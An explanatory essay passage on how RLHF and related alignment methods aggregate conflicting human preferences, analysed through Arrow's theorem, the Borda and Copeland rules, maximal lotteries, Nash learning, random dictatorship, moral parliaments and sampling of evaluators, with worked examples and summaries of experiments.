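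Suppose evaluators rank three answers to one prompt as in the original example: 45% rank them A, B, C; 30% rank them B, C, A; and 25% rank them C, A, B. They compare every pair equally often. A then beats B in 70% of comparisons, B beats C in 75%, and C beats A in 55%. No three scores can reproduce this cycle. The best fit gives A about 0.47, B 0.34 and C 0, which implies that 62% of evaluators prefer A to C, when only 45% do.

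The fitted order (A, B, C) is the same as the Borda count's, and the two always agree when every pair is compared equally often and each answer has its own score. At the best fit, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, since otherwise raising or lowering its score would improve the fit. An answer with a higher score also has more predicted wins, so the scores rank the answers by their actual wins, which are their Borda points (115, 105 and 80 per 100 evaluators). Halpern and colleagues trace the equality of predicted and actual wins to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments.

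In this idealised form, RLHF avoids Arrow's theorem as the Borda count does, by violating independence. Both can also overrule a majority when there is no cycle. In a five-person example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), three people rank blue first, but RLHF favours red, a compromise that nobody ranks last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this preference for compromise may help explain why some models' answers feel like "the safe average".

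The third step can turn a small lead in score into a large lead in probability. Suppose the language model starts by giving A, B and C equally often. After ideal training, it gives answer x with a probability proportional to e^(βr(x)), where β is larger when the penalty for change is weaker. With β = 1, the probabilities are 40% for A, 35% for B and 25% for C. With β = 10, they are 79%, 20% and less than 1%, so C almost disappears although most evaluators prefer it to A.

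Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before they fit the scores. Halpern and colleagues note that this produces the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many pairwise contests they win. Under this rule, blue comes first among the colours. In the original cycle each answer wins one contest, so all three get the same score.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports a 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF respects pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. But one label cannot show which option most people prefer. If 55% of people prefer C to A, a randomly chosen evaluator will choose A 45% of the time.

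### Which answers people compare

The language model usually generates the answers that evaluators compare, so some kinds of answer come up more often than others. The fitted order then depends on each answer's chance of beating one drawn at random from that mix, counting a draw against itself as half a win. In the running example, changing the mix can put any of the three answers first:

| Mix of answers (A, B, C) | A's chance | B's chance | C's chance | Fitted order |
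|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 55% | 52% | 43% | A, B, C |
| 20%, 20%, 60% | 51% | 61% | 46% | B, A, C |
| 60%, 5%, 35% | 49% | 47% | 52% | C, A, B |

The evaluators' preferences are the same in every row. B does well when C is common because B beats C easily. If the mix is 50% A, 10% B and 40% C, all three get the same score. These percentages are the probabilities of the maximal lottery, against which every answer in this example wins as often as it loses.

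Near-duplicates have a similar effect. Suppose the sample includes a paraphrase of C that evaluators like exactly as much as C. If every pair is compared equally often, A now has 70 + 45 + 45 = 160 wins for every 100 evaluators and B has 30 + 75 + 75 = 180, so B overtakes A although nobody has changed their mind about either. A language model can easily produce ten versions of the same answer, so this problem is more likely here than in an election, where someone has to nominate each candidate.

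Halpern and colleagues describe a repair by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. Adding a paraphrase then has little effect on the scores. But the result depends on how developers choose to measure the similarity between answers.

Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* gives other reasons why a real system's voting rule may differ from the Borda count. Developers may collect more comparisons of long or controversial answers, and different groups of evaluators may label different pairs. The same caveats apply to direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

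Even a perfect voting rule would reflect only the preferences of the people who vote. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that if a company pools labels from unrepresentative contractors, it combines their preferences rather than society's.

### Mishra's argument

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) argued that no democratic procedure can use RLHF to align an AI system with everyone, meaning that it would act in line with every user's intentions and values. The first part of his argument uses Arrow's theorem:

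1. Developers learn what the system should do from evaluators, each of whom has a consistent ranking of its possible outputs. These evaluators may even be representative of all users.
2. Developers need a voting rule to turn the rankings into one collective preference.
3. A democratic rule must meet Pareto, independence and transitivity, and have no dictator.
4. By Arrow's theorem, no rule does so when there are three or more outputs.

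Mishra concludes that there is no unique voting rule for training AI systems democratically. This is true in that several imperfect rules are defensible. But the theorem does not show that developers must treat people unequally. The Borda count gives every evaluator the same influence, so anyone who calls it undemocratic must explain why democracy requires independence of irrelevant alternatives. The argument also depends on unrestricted domain, which is missing from Mishra's list of conditions.

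His stronger conclusion, that universal alignment is impossible, rests on a different theorem, which Amartya Sen published in 1970:

1. Each user has some private preferences that nobody else should override, such as a wish not to encounter language that he or she considers racist.
2. Sen proved that if a rule covers all profiles and meets Pareto, it cannot give each of two people the final say over at least one pair of options.
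3. A democratic procedure therefore cannot respect everyone's private preferences.

Mishra illustrates this with three outputs about a political party. Output 1 calls it fascist, output 2 denies this, and output 3 says the matter is complicated. One evaluator ranks them 3, 1, 2, and the other ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra gives the second evaluator the final say between 1 and 3 and between 2 and 3. Output 2 respects both rights, and no other output is better for both people, so there is no conflict. Sen's conflict would arise if the first evaluator also had the final say between 1 and 2. That would rule out output 2, the second evaluator's rights would rule out output 3, and the Pareto condition would rule out output 1, since both evaluators prefer 3 to 1.

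If the system can answer each person separately, it can give both evaluators their favourite, output 3 for the first and output 2 for the second. The conflict can return if they also care about what the other reads. The Stanford chapter calls such preferences "nosy", but they can be reasonable, as when someone does not want others to receive instructions for building a bomb.

Mishra goes further and says that any system built with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect. Sen's theorem doesn't establish this, because it shows only that a rule must fail for some combination of preferences, and the users of a particular system may not have such preferences.

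His practical proposals are easier to defend. He recommends that developers disclose the voting rule they use and build systems for groups with shared values. Different rules can produce different systems from the same comparisons, so an outside auditor would need to know which rule the developer chose.

### Do Arrow's conditions fit?

Dai and Fleisig (2024) argue in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that differences between social choice and RLHF may affect how theorems about voting apply to RLHF.

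A reward model ranks every answer it scores, so developers who use one accept Arrow's collective ordering condition. But users see only the answers. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Social Choice for AI Alignment* that, instead of a ranking, a group could choose probabilities for different answers, or a small set of answers for the system to present together. An ordering is still useful in training, because a scoring formula can be applied to answers that nobody has compared.

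The options are also hard to define. They could be a few answers to one prompt, every possible answer, or whole AI systems. The sample of answers is partly accidental, so there is good reason to want the order of two answers not to depend on which others are in it. Conitzer and colleagues nevertheless draw the usual lesson from Arrow's theorem, that a group must relax this independence to avoid dictators and vetoes. They consider a different condition, independence of clones, especially relevant to chatbots. It requires that near-duplicates not affect the choice among other answers.

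For some prompts, developers don't need a rule that covers every profile, because evaluators will usually agree, for example, that working code is better than code that fails. But a general-purpose chatbot also answers questions about politics and religion, and its developers cannot know in advance that people's views on all these topics will fit a pattern that prevents cycles.

Developers also have less information than Arrow assumed. Each evaluator typically compares only a few pairs, so the pooled data give the share of people who prefer x to y, but not anyone's whole ranking. Sprumont's point about random ballot applies here too. Two profiles can both split every pair evenly, even though B is nobody's first choice in one and half the evaluators' first choice in the other. RLHF must give the same scores in both cases.

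Giving different answers to different users removes much of the need for a collective choice. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a group splitting up to eat at several restaurants instead of making everyone eat at one. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that train separate reward models for groups, or adjust a shared one to each user. They warn that personalised answers may narrow what people read and reinforce their existing views. But some decisions must apply to everyone, such as whether a system should help users commit crimes. People still have to settle on a common rule for these, so Arrow's theorem remains relevant.

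### What the scores say about strength of preference

The scores in a reward model look like utilities. If they measured how much each answer mattered to each person, on a scale that allowed comparisons between people, developers could add them up and avoid Arrow's theorem, as Sen's work on utility showed.

The scores do not provide this information. Suppose evaluators choose x over y 55% of the time. Each of them might prefer x by 0.2 on their own Bradley–Terry scale, or 56% might prefer x by 4 points and 44% prefer y by 8.8. Both groups produce the same 55%, and so the same fitted scores. But average utility is higher for x by 0.2 in the first group and for y by about 1.6 in the second. Halpern and colleagues explain that comparisons pooled in this way cannot reliably identify the answer with the highest total utility unless the chance of choosing an answer rises linearly with its lead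 in utility.

Treating these numbers as comparable utilities requires a further assumption. Someone who chooses x 98% of the time may care deeply about the difference, or may just be a careful reader who notices that x is slightly better. The Bradley–Terry model alone cannot distinguish these cases.

With richer data, developers could consider other goals, such as favouring an answer that everyone finds fairly good over one that divides people. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions about the structure of people's preferences, two comparisons from each evaluator can reveal how common each type of preference is in the population. The time people take to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

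### When no scores can match the majorities

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if there are no tied majorities, a reward model can match the majority preference on every pair of answers if and only if there is no majority cycle. A reward model's scores always form a ranking, so they cannot reproduce a cycle. If there is no cycle, the majority preferences rank the answers, and developers can assign scores in that order.

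This is closer to Condorcet's paradox than to Arrow's theorem, because it assumes that the scores should follow the majority. It also doesn't show that ordinary RLHF will find the right scores when they exist. The five people choosing a colour have no majority cycle, yet the Borda count still puts red above blue.

Liu and colleagues also estimate how often cycles occur. When they randomly drew the shares of evaluators holding each of the six possible rankings of three answers, about 6% of the draws produced a cycle. As the number of answers grows, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 100% exponentially fast. For example, if three evaluators rank the answers at random, any three answers have a 5.6% chance of forming a cycle. A list of 300 answers can be split into 100 separate groups of three, so the chance that at least one group forms a cycle is about 99.7%.

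The same exponential result holds under the Luce model, in which some answers are more popular than others. Each evaluator builds a ranking by drawing answers one after another, with probabilities proportional to fixed weights. The weights must stay within set limits, so no answer can be overwhelmingly more popular than the rest.

But all evaluators in this model use the same weights. If those weights differ from answer to answer and the list of answers stays the same, a large enough group will almost certainly rank the answers by weight, without a cycle. The theorem keeps the number of evaluators fixed while the number of answers grows, so its cycles come largely from chance in small groups, not from lasting differences in people's values. A cycle among the worst answers would also matter little if everyone agreed on the best one. The estimates show that cycles are hard to avoid in theory,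 but not how often they affect the answers that real systems give.

### When everyone agrees and the reward model does not

A reward model must score even answers nobody has judged, so it has to use a formula and cannot give every possible answer its own unrelated score. In the simplest version, each answer has a list of numerical features, and its score is a weighted sum of them. Researchers call the study of such rules linear social choice.

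Ge and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that fitting a linear reward model can violate Pareto. Here is a version of their counterexample with three evaluators. Each answer has two features, x and y. Two evaluators like answers with a high x + y, while the third likes answers with a low x:

| Answer | Features (x, y) | First two evaluators' value | Third evaluator's value | Fitted score |
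|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 | 0.94 |
| b | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 0.47 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | (−0.01, 0.02) | 0.01 | 0.01 | about −0.005 |

The evaluators split two to one on every pair among a, b and c. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to these three answers gives a score of about 0.47x, with no weight on y. Ge and colleagues then add a near-copy of each answer, which hardly changes the fit. All three evaluators prefer c′ to c, but the reward model gives c′ the lower score. The unanimous comparison has little influence on the fit because the features of c and c′ are so similar.

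This failure comes from the formula, not from the Borda count, which always satisfies the Pareto condition. It is more troubling than a violation of independence, because hardly anyone would defend overruling a unanimous preference. But the linear model is a simplification. Halpern and colleagues point out that developers often train the features as well as the weights.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) investigates whether more flexible formulas solve the problem. It treats principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the voters. With so few voters, unanimity is more common than in a large group of people. Violating Pareto could then mean giving the higher score to an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic.

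They prove that both Pareto and agreement with a consistent majority ranking can fail even if the formula is a polynomial, which includes powers and products of the features up to a fixed degree. Pareto can also fail for a neural network with one hidden layer, if its size is fixed and its parameters are bounded. But the polynomial counterexample needs more answers as the degree rises, from 8 for degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a very flexible reward model will fail on a small set of answers.

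Developers may be able to avoid the problem by choosing the comparisons carefully. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, under suitable assumptions, linear reward models satisfy the Pareto condition if the differences between compared answers are all the same size and point equally often in every direction. Common or large differences then can't dominate the fit. Real data will not meet these requirements exactly, and even when they hold, the scores can still contradict a consistent majority ranking.

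Another possibility is to change the voting rule. Ge and colleagues adapted a different rule to linear reward models and recovered both guarantees, but unlike standard training, their method does not minimise a loss. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that maximising total welfare in the linear setting is a linear optimisation problem, and that developers can use the same approach to pursue other social goals.

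### Cycles in preference data

How much cycles matter in practice depends on how often they occur among the people who evaluate answers. Cycles are rare in large electorates that choose among a few candidates, but 26% of the small online polls had no Condorcet winner. Like the polls, RLHF has many options and often only a few judgements on each pair. But some answers are plainly wrong or badly written, which should make cycles less common.

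*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large collection of preference data, says that human preferences are often intransitive but does not give the share of comparisons that form cycles. Its developers corrected these inconsistencies or gave them less weight before training. This makes sense if an evaluator clicked the wrong button, but a cycle can also come from combining the rankings of people who are each consistent. Removing that kind of cycle would hide a real disagreement.

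*Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats measures such as accuracy and running time as voters that rank language models, and finds a cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects in a standard knowledge test. The high figure is not surprising, because the method counts a subject if any three of six measures produce a cycle among any three models. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) finds no cycles in a small comparison of models, but cautions that larger and more varied comparisons are more likely to produce them. Neither result shows how often people's majority preferences over a chatbot's answers form cycles.

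Language models can also have cyclic preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) asks a model to choose repeatedly between pairs of items and explains the resulting cycles as a mixture of several consistent rankings. Developers increasingly use language models in place of human evaluators, but replacing a crowd with one model would not guarantee consistent comparisons.

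To measure majority cycles directly, researchers would need many people to compare the same three answers in all three pairings. They would also need enough judgements to distinguish a real majority from chance, especially when margins are as small as the 19 votes that completed the cycle in Minneapolis.

### What people would want if they knew more

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, proposed in 2004 that a powerful AI system should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, an idea he called coherent extrapolated volition. The Alignment Forum post *Cognitive Neuroscience, Arrow's Impossibility Theorem, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* links it to Arrow's theorem. Better information would settle some disagreements, such as which of two medicines works, but three well-informed people could still each want the largest share of a fixed sum. Arrow's theorem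 applies to their idealised rankings as much as to their present ones. The Deliberative Polls suggest that learning can make preferences more orderly without producing agreement. A system could act only where everyone's idealised wishes agree, but then, like Sen's rule of unanimous consent, it would leave most disagreements as ties. To resolve them, it would need a way to weigh some people's wishes against others', and people might not agree on one even if they thought more clearly.

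## Lotteries and citizens' panels in aligning AI

A developer facing conflicting wishes can randomly choose a chatbot's answer, the person whose values the system follows, or the people to consult. Language models already choose their answers at random according to probabilities, so a lottery over answers only requires setting those probabilities differently.

### A model that no rival beats on average

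Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, replaces the reward model's single score with an estimate of how likely a randomly chosen evaluator is to prefer one answer to another. Two language models can then compete by answering the same prompt, and the model whose answer the evaluator prefers wins. The goal of training is to find the model whose lowest chance of winning against any rival is as high as possible. Because the game is the same for both players, that chance is 50%, so no rival beats the model more than half the time.

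In the original cycle, a model that always gives A loses to a rival that always gives C. A model that gives A 50% of the time, B 10% and C 40% does not lose to any rival on average, because each answer wins exactly half its comparisons against that mix.

These odds are the maximal lottery. Hollender and Kraiczy explain that the two games have the same solutions because their payoffs differ only in scale. An answer that wins a share P of comparisons has a majority margin of 2P − 1 as a share of all voters. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that the solutions still match when evaluators like two answers equally, provided they choose between them at random. Evaluators who tend to pick whichever answer they see first would break this assumption, so developers need to shuffle the order.

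Developers usually search for this model by letting it play against itself. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, Direct Nash Optimization. In each round, the method scores answers by their chance of beating an answer drawn from the current model, then makes higher-scoring answers more likely in the next round.

If the model starts by giving A, B and C equally often, their scores are 55%, 52% and 43%, so A becomes more common. But once A dominates and B is rare, C wins more than half its comparisons, because it beats A and loses only to B. C then becomes more common, which helps B. The model's odds of giving each answer may keep cycling, but their averages over many rounds approach 50% for A, 10% for B and 40% for C. Unlike ordinary RLHF, which scores answers against a fixed mix, this method uses a mix that changes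 with the model and settles only where no answer has an advantage.

Halpern and colleagues note that the match with maximal lotteries is exact when there is one prompt, a finite list of answers and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. In practice developers keep the penalty, which pulls the probabilities of the answers towards those of the starting model.

They also report a result by Gölz and colleagues on how much utility Nash learning can lose. The result assumes that each evaluator labels one pair, with choices that follow the Bradley–Terry model. Let η measure how sharply those choices respond to differences in utility. For large η, the best possible average utility can be about η/2 times what Nash learning achieves, and no other method has a better worst case. For RLHF, the worst ratio is at least about η. Even the best method can do badly because evaluators who almost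 always choose the answer they prefer reveal little about how strongly they prefer it.

### From three colours to benchmark tests

*Jackpot!* tests the idea on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The model's task is to name a favourite colour from red, green and blue. For each simulated population, a program made 2,048 comparisons, each time picking two colours and one person at random and recording which colour that person preferred. One copy of the model then learned from these comparisons through standard RLHF, and another through self-play.

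| Simulated population | Standard RLHF | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Two people rank red, green, blue; three rank blue, red, green | Red almost always | Blue almost always |
| The same people without green | Blue almost always | Blue almost always |
| Three people whose majorities form a cycle | Green almost always | Each colour about a third of the time |

The first population is the earlier five-person example, where red has the highest Borda score and RLHF favours it. Removing green switches the result to blue. In the cycle, all three colours have equal Borda scores, so the result depends on small accidents of training.

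The results match the theory's predictions, but the case is very easy, with one prompt and three one-word answers. *Jackpot!* also presents the second row as evidence that maximal lotteries satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives. That test was bound to succeed because blue beats both rivals. If the preferences formed a cycle, removing one colour would change the others' chances even under maximal lotteries.

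Tests on larger models instead measure how often a model's answers beat another model's. Tsai and colleagues applied a practical version of Direct Nash Optimization to two open models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion). In each of three rounds, the model wrote several answers to every prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4o rated these and an answer of its own, and training favoured the higher-rated answer in pairs with a large enough gap in ratings. Before training, Llama won 31.7% of comparisons with GPT-4o's answers, corrected for length, and Mistral won 6.8%. After the three rounds, Llama won 45.3% and Mistral 18.4%.

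These are large gains, but each comes from a single run, and GPT-4o was both teacher and judge. Tsai and colleagues cite evidence that judges favour models trained on their own output. When larger open models replaced GPT-4o as the teacher, Llama kept 62% of its gain and Mistral 82%, so this bias probably doesn't explain all of the gains. A more basic limitation for Arrow's problem is that one rater who gives every answer a number puts the answers in order, so the ratings cannot contain a cycle. The experiment shows that the training method can improve a model, but not how well it would handle a crowd that disagrees.

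In *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) extend the game from one opponent to a population. They report better results than earlier Nash methods on instruction-following tests, including when the annotators differ from one another.

### Drawing one person's values

In the AI counterpart of random ballot, the developer draws a person at random and lets the system act on that person's values. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* analyses this in a model where the system repeatedly chooses between two options. As in linear social choice, each person's utility is a weighted sum of an option's numerical features. The paper summarises a system by its "impact", which lists how much its choices shift each feature, on average, compared with choosing at random. A person's gain over choosing at random is the sum of these shifts,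 using that person's weights.

Suppose a chatbot must choose between brief and detailed answers, and equally often between a formal and a casual tone. Ann gains 4 from a brief answer instead of a detailed one, and 1 from a formal tone instead of a casual one. Bob gains 1 from detail and 3 from a casual tone. If a lottery with equal chances decides whether the chatbot follows Ann's or Bob's preference, each option has a 50% chance, so on average both do no better than if the chatbot chose at random. If the chatbot is instead always brief and casual, each gives up what matters less to them, and over one choice of each kind Ann does better than under the lottery by 1.5 and Bob by 1.

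The paper proves that this loss can come arbitrarily close to the whole gain. The loss can arise when most people weakly prefer one option and a few strongly prefer the opposite, because the draw usually picks someone from the majority. A majority vote would also fail the minority in this case.

In exchange, the draw is strategy-proof, as random ballot is, but so are other rules in this model. Any rule is strategy-proof if it settles each choice separately, depends only on which side each person takes, and never becomes less likely to choose an option when that option gains a supporter. Majority voting on each choice meets these conditions. Gibbard's theorem shows that random dictatorship is the only strategy-proof rule that respects unanimity, but it assumes that people may rank three or more outcomes in any order. Here every choice has two options and utilities add up across choices, so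 other rules can also be strategy-proof.

The developer also doesn't need a separate model for every person, because a single set of parameters can reproduce each person's average gain from the draw, either exactly or as closely as desired. For Ann and Bob, this would be one model whose length is decided by one coin toss and whose tone is decided by a second.

Ordinary RLHF is already close to this. If the training questions match those the system later faces, it has the same impact as a system that answers each question by picking a random labeller and copying their choice. The earlier comparison with the Borda count concerned how the scores rank answers. A system that always gives the highest-scoring answer follows that ranking, but the systems in this paper choose between two answers with the probabilities that the scores imply.

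*Algorithmic Impact* measures how much welfare the draw loses in less artificial cases by estimating people's values from four sets of real choices. Respondents chose which of two patients should get a kidney, 19 stakeholders of the charity 412 Food Rescue chose who should receive donated food, 2,387 annotators compared chatbot answers, and participants in the online Moral Machine experiment decided whom to save in trolley problems. The loss below is the share of the largest possible total gain that an equal-chance draw gives up.

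| Choices | Average majority margin | Choices predicted correctly | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 0.66 | 87.8% | 15.7% |
| Chatbot answers | 0.60 | 74.5% | 26.0% |
| Food distribution | 0.52 | 79.5% | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 0.41 | 60.1% | 41.8% |

The loss grows as majorities narrow. In the kidney and food datasets, people mostly want the same things to different degrees, while in the other two datasets they often want opposite things. The third column shows how well the estimated values predict choices left out of the estimate. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the figure for trolley problems is based on a poor estimate of what people want.

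When people's choices are nearly deterministic, the gains also vary less from person to person under the draw than under the other methods tested. The draw still leaves some annotators worse off than they would be with a chatbot that chose answers at random. A developer can prevent this by setting a minimum gain for everyone and maximising the total gain subject to that minimum. In the data on chatbot answers, this lowers the average gain, mainly because of a small number of people whom the minimum protects.

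### A parliament of moral theories

A person who is unsure which moral theory is right can use the same kind of draw to settle disagreements between theories. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) propose imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's confidence in it. An AI system could use the same procedure if its developers were unsure what values to give it.

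In their example, Kira is ordering dinner. She has 40% confidence in a theory that counts only human welfare and recommends the pork pie, which she would enjoy most. She has 30% confidence in a theory that also counts pigs but not clams and recommends linguine with clams, and 10% in one that counts all animals and recommends lentil curry. Her remaining 20% is in a rule that forbids eating pork but permits the linguine or the curry.

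Following her favourite theory would lead Kira to the pie, while choosing the dish most likely to be permissible would lead her to the linguine, which has a 50% chance. Neither method accounts for how much is at stake. Under the first theory, the choice only slightly affects pleasure, while under the others it involves slaughter or a forbidden act. Weighing the theories by their stakes would probably favour the curry, but that requires a common scale for theories that measure wrongness differently. The same problem arises when comparing utilities between people. Weighing by stakes also lets a theory with very little support determine the choice if it assigns enormous stakes.

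Newberry and Ord tentatively recommend proportional chances voting. Each delegate has one vote on each motion, and an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Before voting, the delegates can trade votes, propose new options and agree on compromises. Without bargaining, the pie would have a 40% chance. But the human-welfare delegates care little about dinner, so they might vote for the curry in return for support on, say, how much Kira gives to hospitals. The curry could then win with certainty, without anyone having to measure the stakes on a common scale.

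The element of chance gives small groups something to trade. Under plurality voting, if 51 of 100 delegates represent one theory, they win every motion and don't need the others' votes. Under proportional chances, each vote they gain raises their chance of winning by one percentage point, so they have a reason to bargain with every other delegate.

Random ballot gives voters no reason to keep such agreements. The moral parliament avoids this problem only if its delegates keep their promises, which is easier to assume of imaginary delegates than of voters casting secret ballots.

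### Sampling the people consulted

Most people affected by an AI system will never judge its answers, so developers must rely on a sample. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) models this as a large population with views on many issues. The developer sees only a limited number of these views, each from a random person on a random issue, with more important issues more likely to come up. The developer then uses this sample to choose among the systems it can build, each of which takes a position on every issue.

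A system may fit the sample much better than it fits the public. Suppose the public splits 60–40 on each of 20 yes-or-no issues, and the developer asks one random person about each issue. A system that copies all 20 replies agrees with the whole sample. But each reply has a 40% chance of coming from the minority, so the system agrees with a random member of the public on only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the issues on average. Siding with the majority on every issue would raise this to 60%. If the developer asks 101 people about each issue and follows the majority of their replies, average agreement is nearly 60%.

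For issues with two outcomes, Qiu proves that a sample is large enough if its size is at least

(c/ε²) × V × (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)).

Here ε is the largest acceptable gap between a system's agreement with the sample and its agreement with the public, δ is the acceptable risk of exceeding that gap, and c is a constant. V measures the flexibility of the available systems as the largest number of issues on which they can produce every possible combination of positions, which is 20 in the example. Halving the acceptable gap requires somewhat more than four times as many judgements. Population size doesn't appear in the formula, so the sample size needed for a city is also enough for the world, provided the sample is drawn at random from the whole world.

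A good sample does not avoid Arrow's theorem. Qiu proves that, with three or more outcomes per issue, no sampling-based method can satisfy versions of Pareto and independence and also produce results that converge. If the available systems cannot take every combination of positions, the impossibility depends on whether some issue still allows a certain kind of cycle. Likewise, a panel chosen by lot usually has the same cycle as the public.

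Qiu's guarantee depends on random selection, a condition that the consultations behind *Algorithmic Impact* do not meet. The data on chatbot answers come from Community Alignment, which has over 200,000 comparisons by more than 3,000 annotators in five countries. The analysis kept only annotators with at least 20 responses, and for the trolley problems only people with between 100 and 500 responses. These limits make the estimates more reliable but favour people willing to answer many questions. The 19 people consulted about food took part as stakeholders of the charity, which makes sense for a local service, but they were not drawn by lot from the public. In all these cases the analysis combined people's estimated values in simulated systems, so it shows what different rules would do with public input but did not change any system in use.

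### A million answers, or one decision

Random draws suit a chatbot that gives a million answers on matters of taste. If it follows the values of a newly drawn person each time, a group that makes up 1% of the population gets the answer it prefers about 10,000 times. The equivalence in *Algorithmic Impact* between drawing a person for each answer and drawing one person permanently holds only on average. If the single draw picks Ann, every answer is brief and formal, and Bob never gets the style he prefers. With a new draw for each answer, Ann and Bob both end up close to the average.

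Averaging over many answers works only if no single answer can do much harm. If 1% of people would let a chatbot explain how to make a poison, and the chatbot picks each answer by a lottery weighted by people's views, a user who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting the instructions at least once. Developers need a fixed rule for such questions, even if they leave tone to a lottery.

Some decisions are made only once and can't be undone, such as whether to publish the parameters of a powerful model. Random dictatorship might then pick an extreme option that only 1% of people support. A maximal lottery avoids this risk if the option loses to every other in a one-on-one vote. In a cycle, though, a maximal lottery could still pick an option like B in the original example, which has a 10% chance even though 70% of people prefer A. It can also ignore a large minority with everything to lose,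 because a bare majority with a mild preference wins outright.

In the moral parliament, the other delegates could offer the extreme theory's supporters concessions to vote for something safer. That lowers the risk, but it also rewards those supporters for threatening a disaster. Nick Bostrom, who first suggested the parliament, proposed an informal version in which the delegates bargain as if chance would decide, but the option with the most votes wins. This removes the risk of an unlucky draw but requires the delegates to be mistaken about their own rules.

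A majority vote in a random sample nearly eliminates the risk from extreme minorities, but it can still go against the public on close questions. If the public favours an option by 51 to 49, a random panel of 101 votes the other way about 42% of the time, and a random sample of 10,000 does so about 2% of the time. Over many questions these errors partly cancel out. For irreversible decisions, the organisers can consult more people or require a larger majority.

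### Consistency, consent and the menu

A system that draws its answers by lot may give different answers to two people, or to the same person on different days. This is a much more serious fault when the question is whether a medicine is safe than when it is which poem to read. Developers could make the draw once for each user and topic and keep the result, so that each user gets consistent answers, though answers may still differ between users. Halpern and colleagues see a benefit in the variety, because models trained to maximise one score tend to repeat a few answers, which is a drawback in creative work.

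Consent is harder to secure. People who use a chatbot didn't choose its labellers and may not know that a draw took place. Defenders of lotteries can claim an equal chance only for the people in the pool. *Algorithmic Impact* points out that ordinary RLHF already gives people unequal weight through the choice of who labels the data, whereas an explicit lottery at least makes the weights visible so that others can dispute them. That is a good reply to anyone who prefers the present arrangement, but people haven't agreed to the weights just because they can see them. A dissatisfied chatbot user can switch to another company, though, which a patient waiting for a kidney usually can't do.

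All these methods also need someone to decide what the options are. In Nash learning, the starting model writes most of the answers, and the penalty keeps the result close to that model's behavior. Exact copies of an answer don't affect a maximal lottery, but Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can, however slight the differences. Newberry and Ord would let common sense determine which motions come before the parliament, which keeps out absurd proposals but gives great power to whoever decides what is absurd. In Qiu's model, someone has to specify which issues matter most and which systems are possible. *Algorithmic Impact* acknowledges that its weights and minimum gains concentrate power in whoever sets them, and leaves open who that should be. A panel drawn by lot could set them, much as Belgium's permanent chamber chooses topics for other assemblies, but the company would still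 control what the panel could learn about the system.
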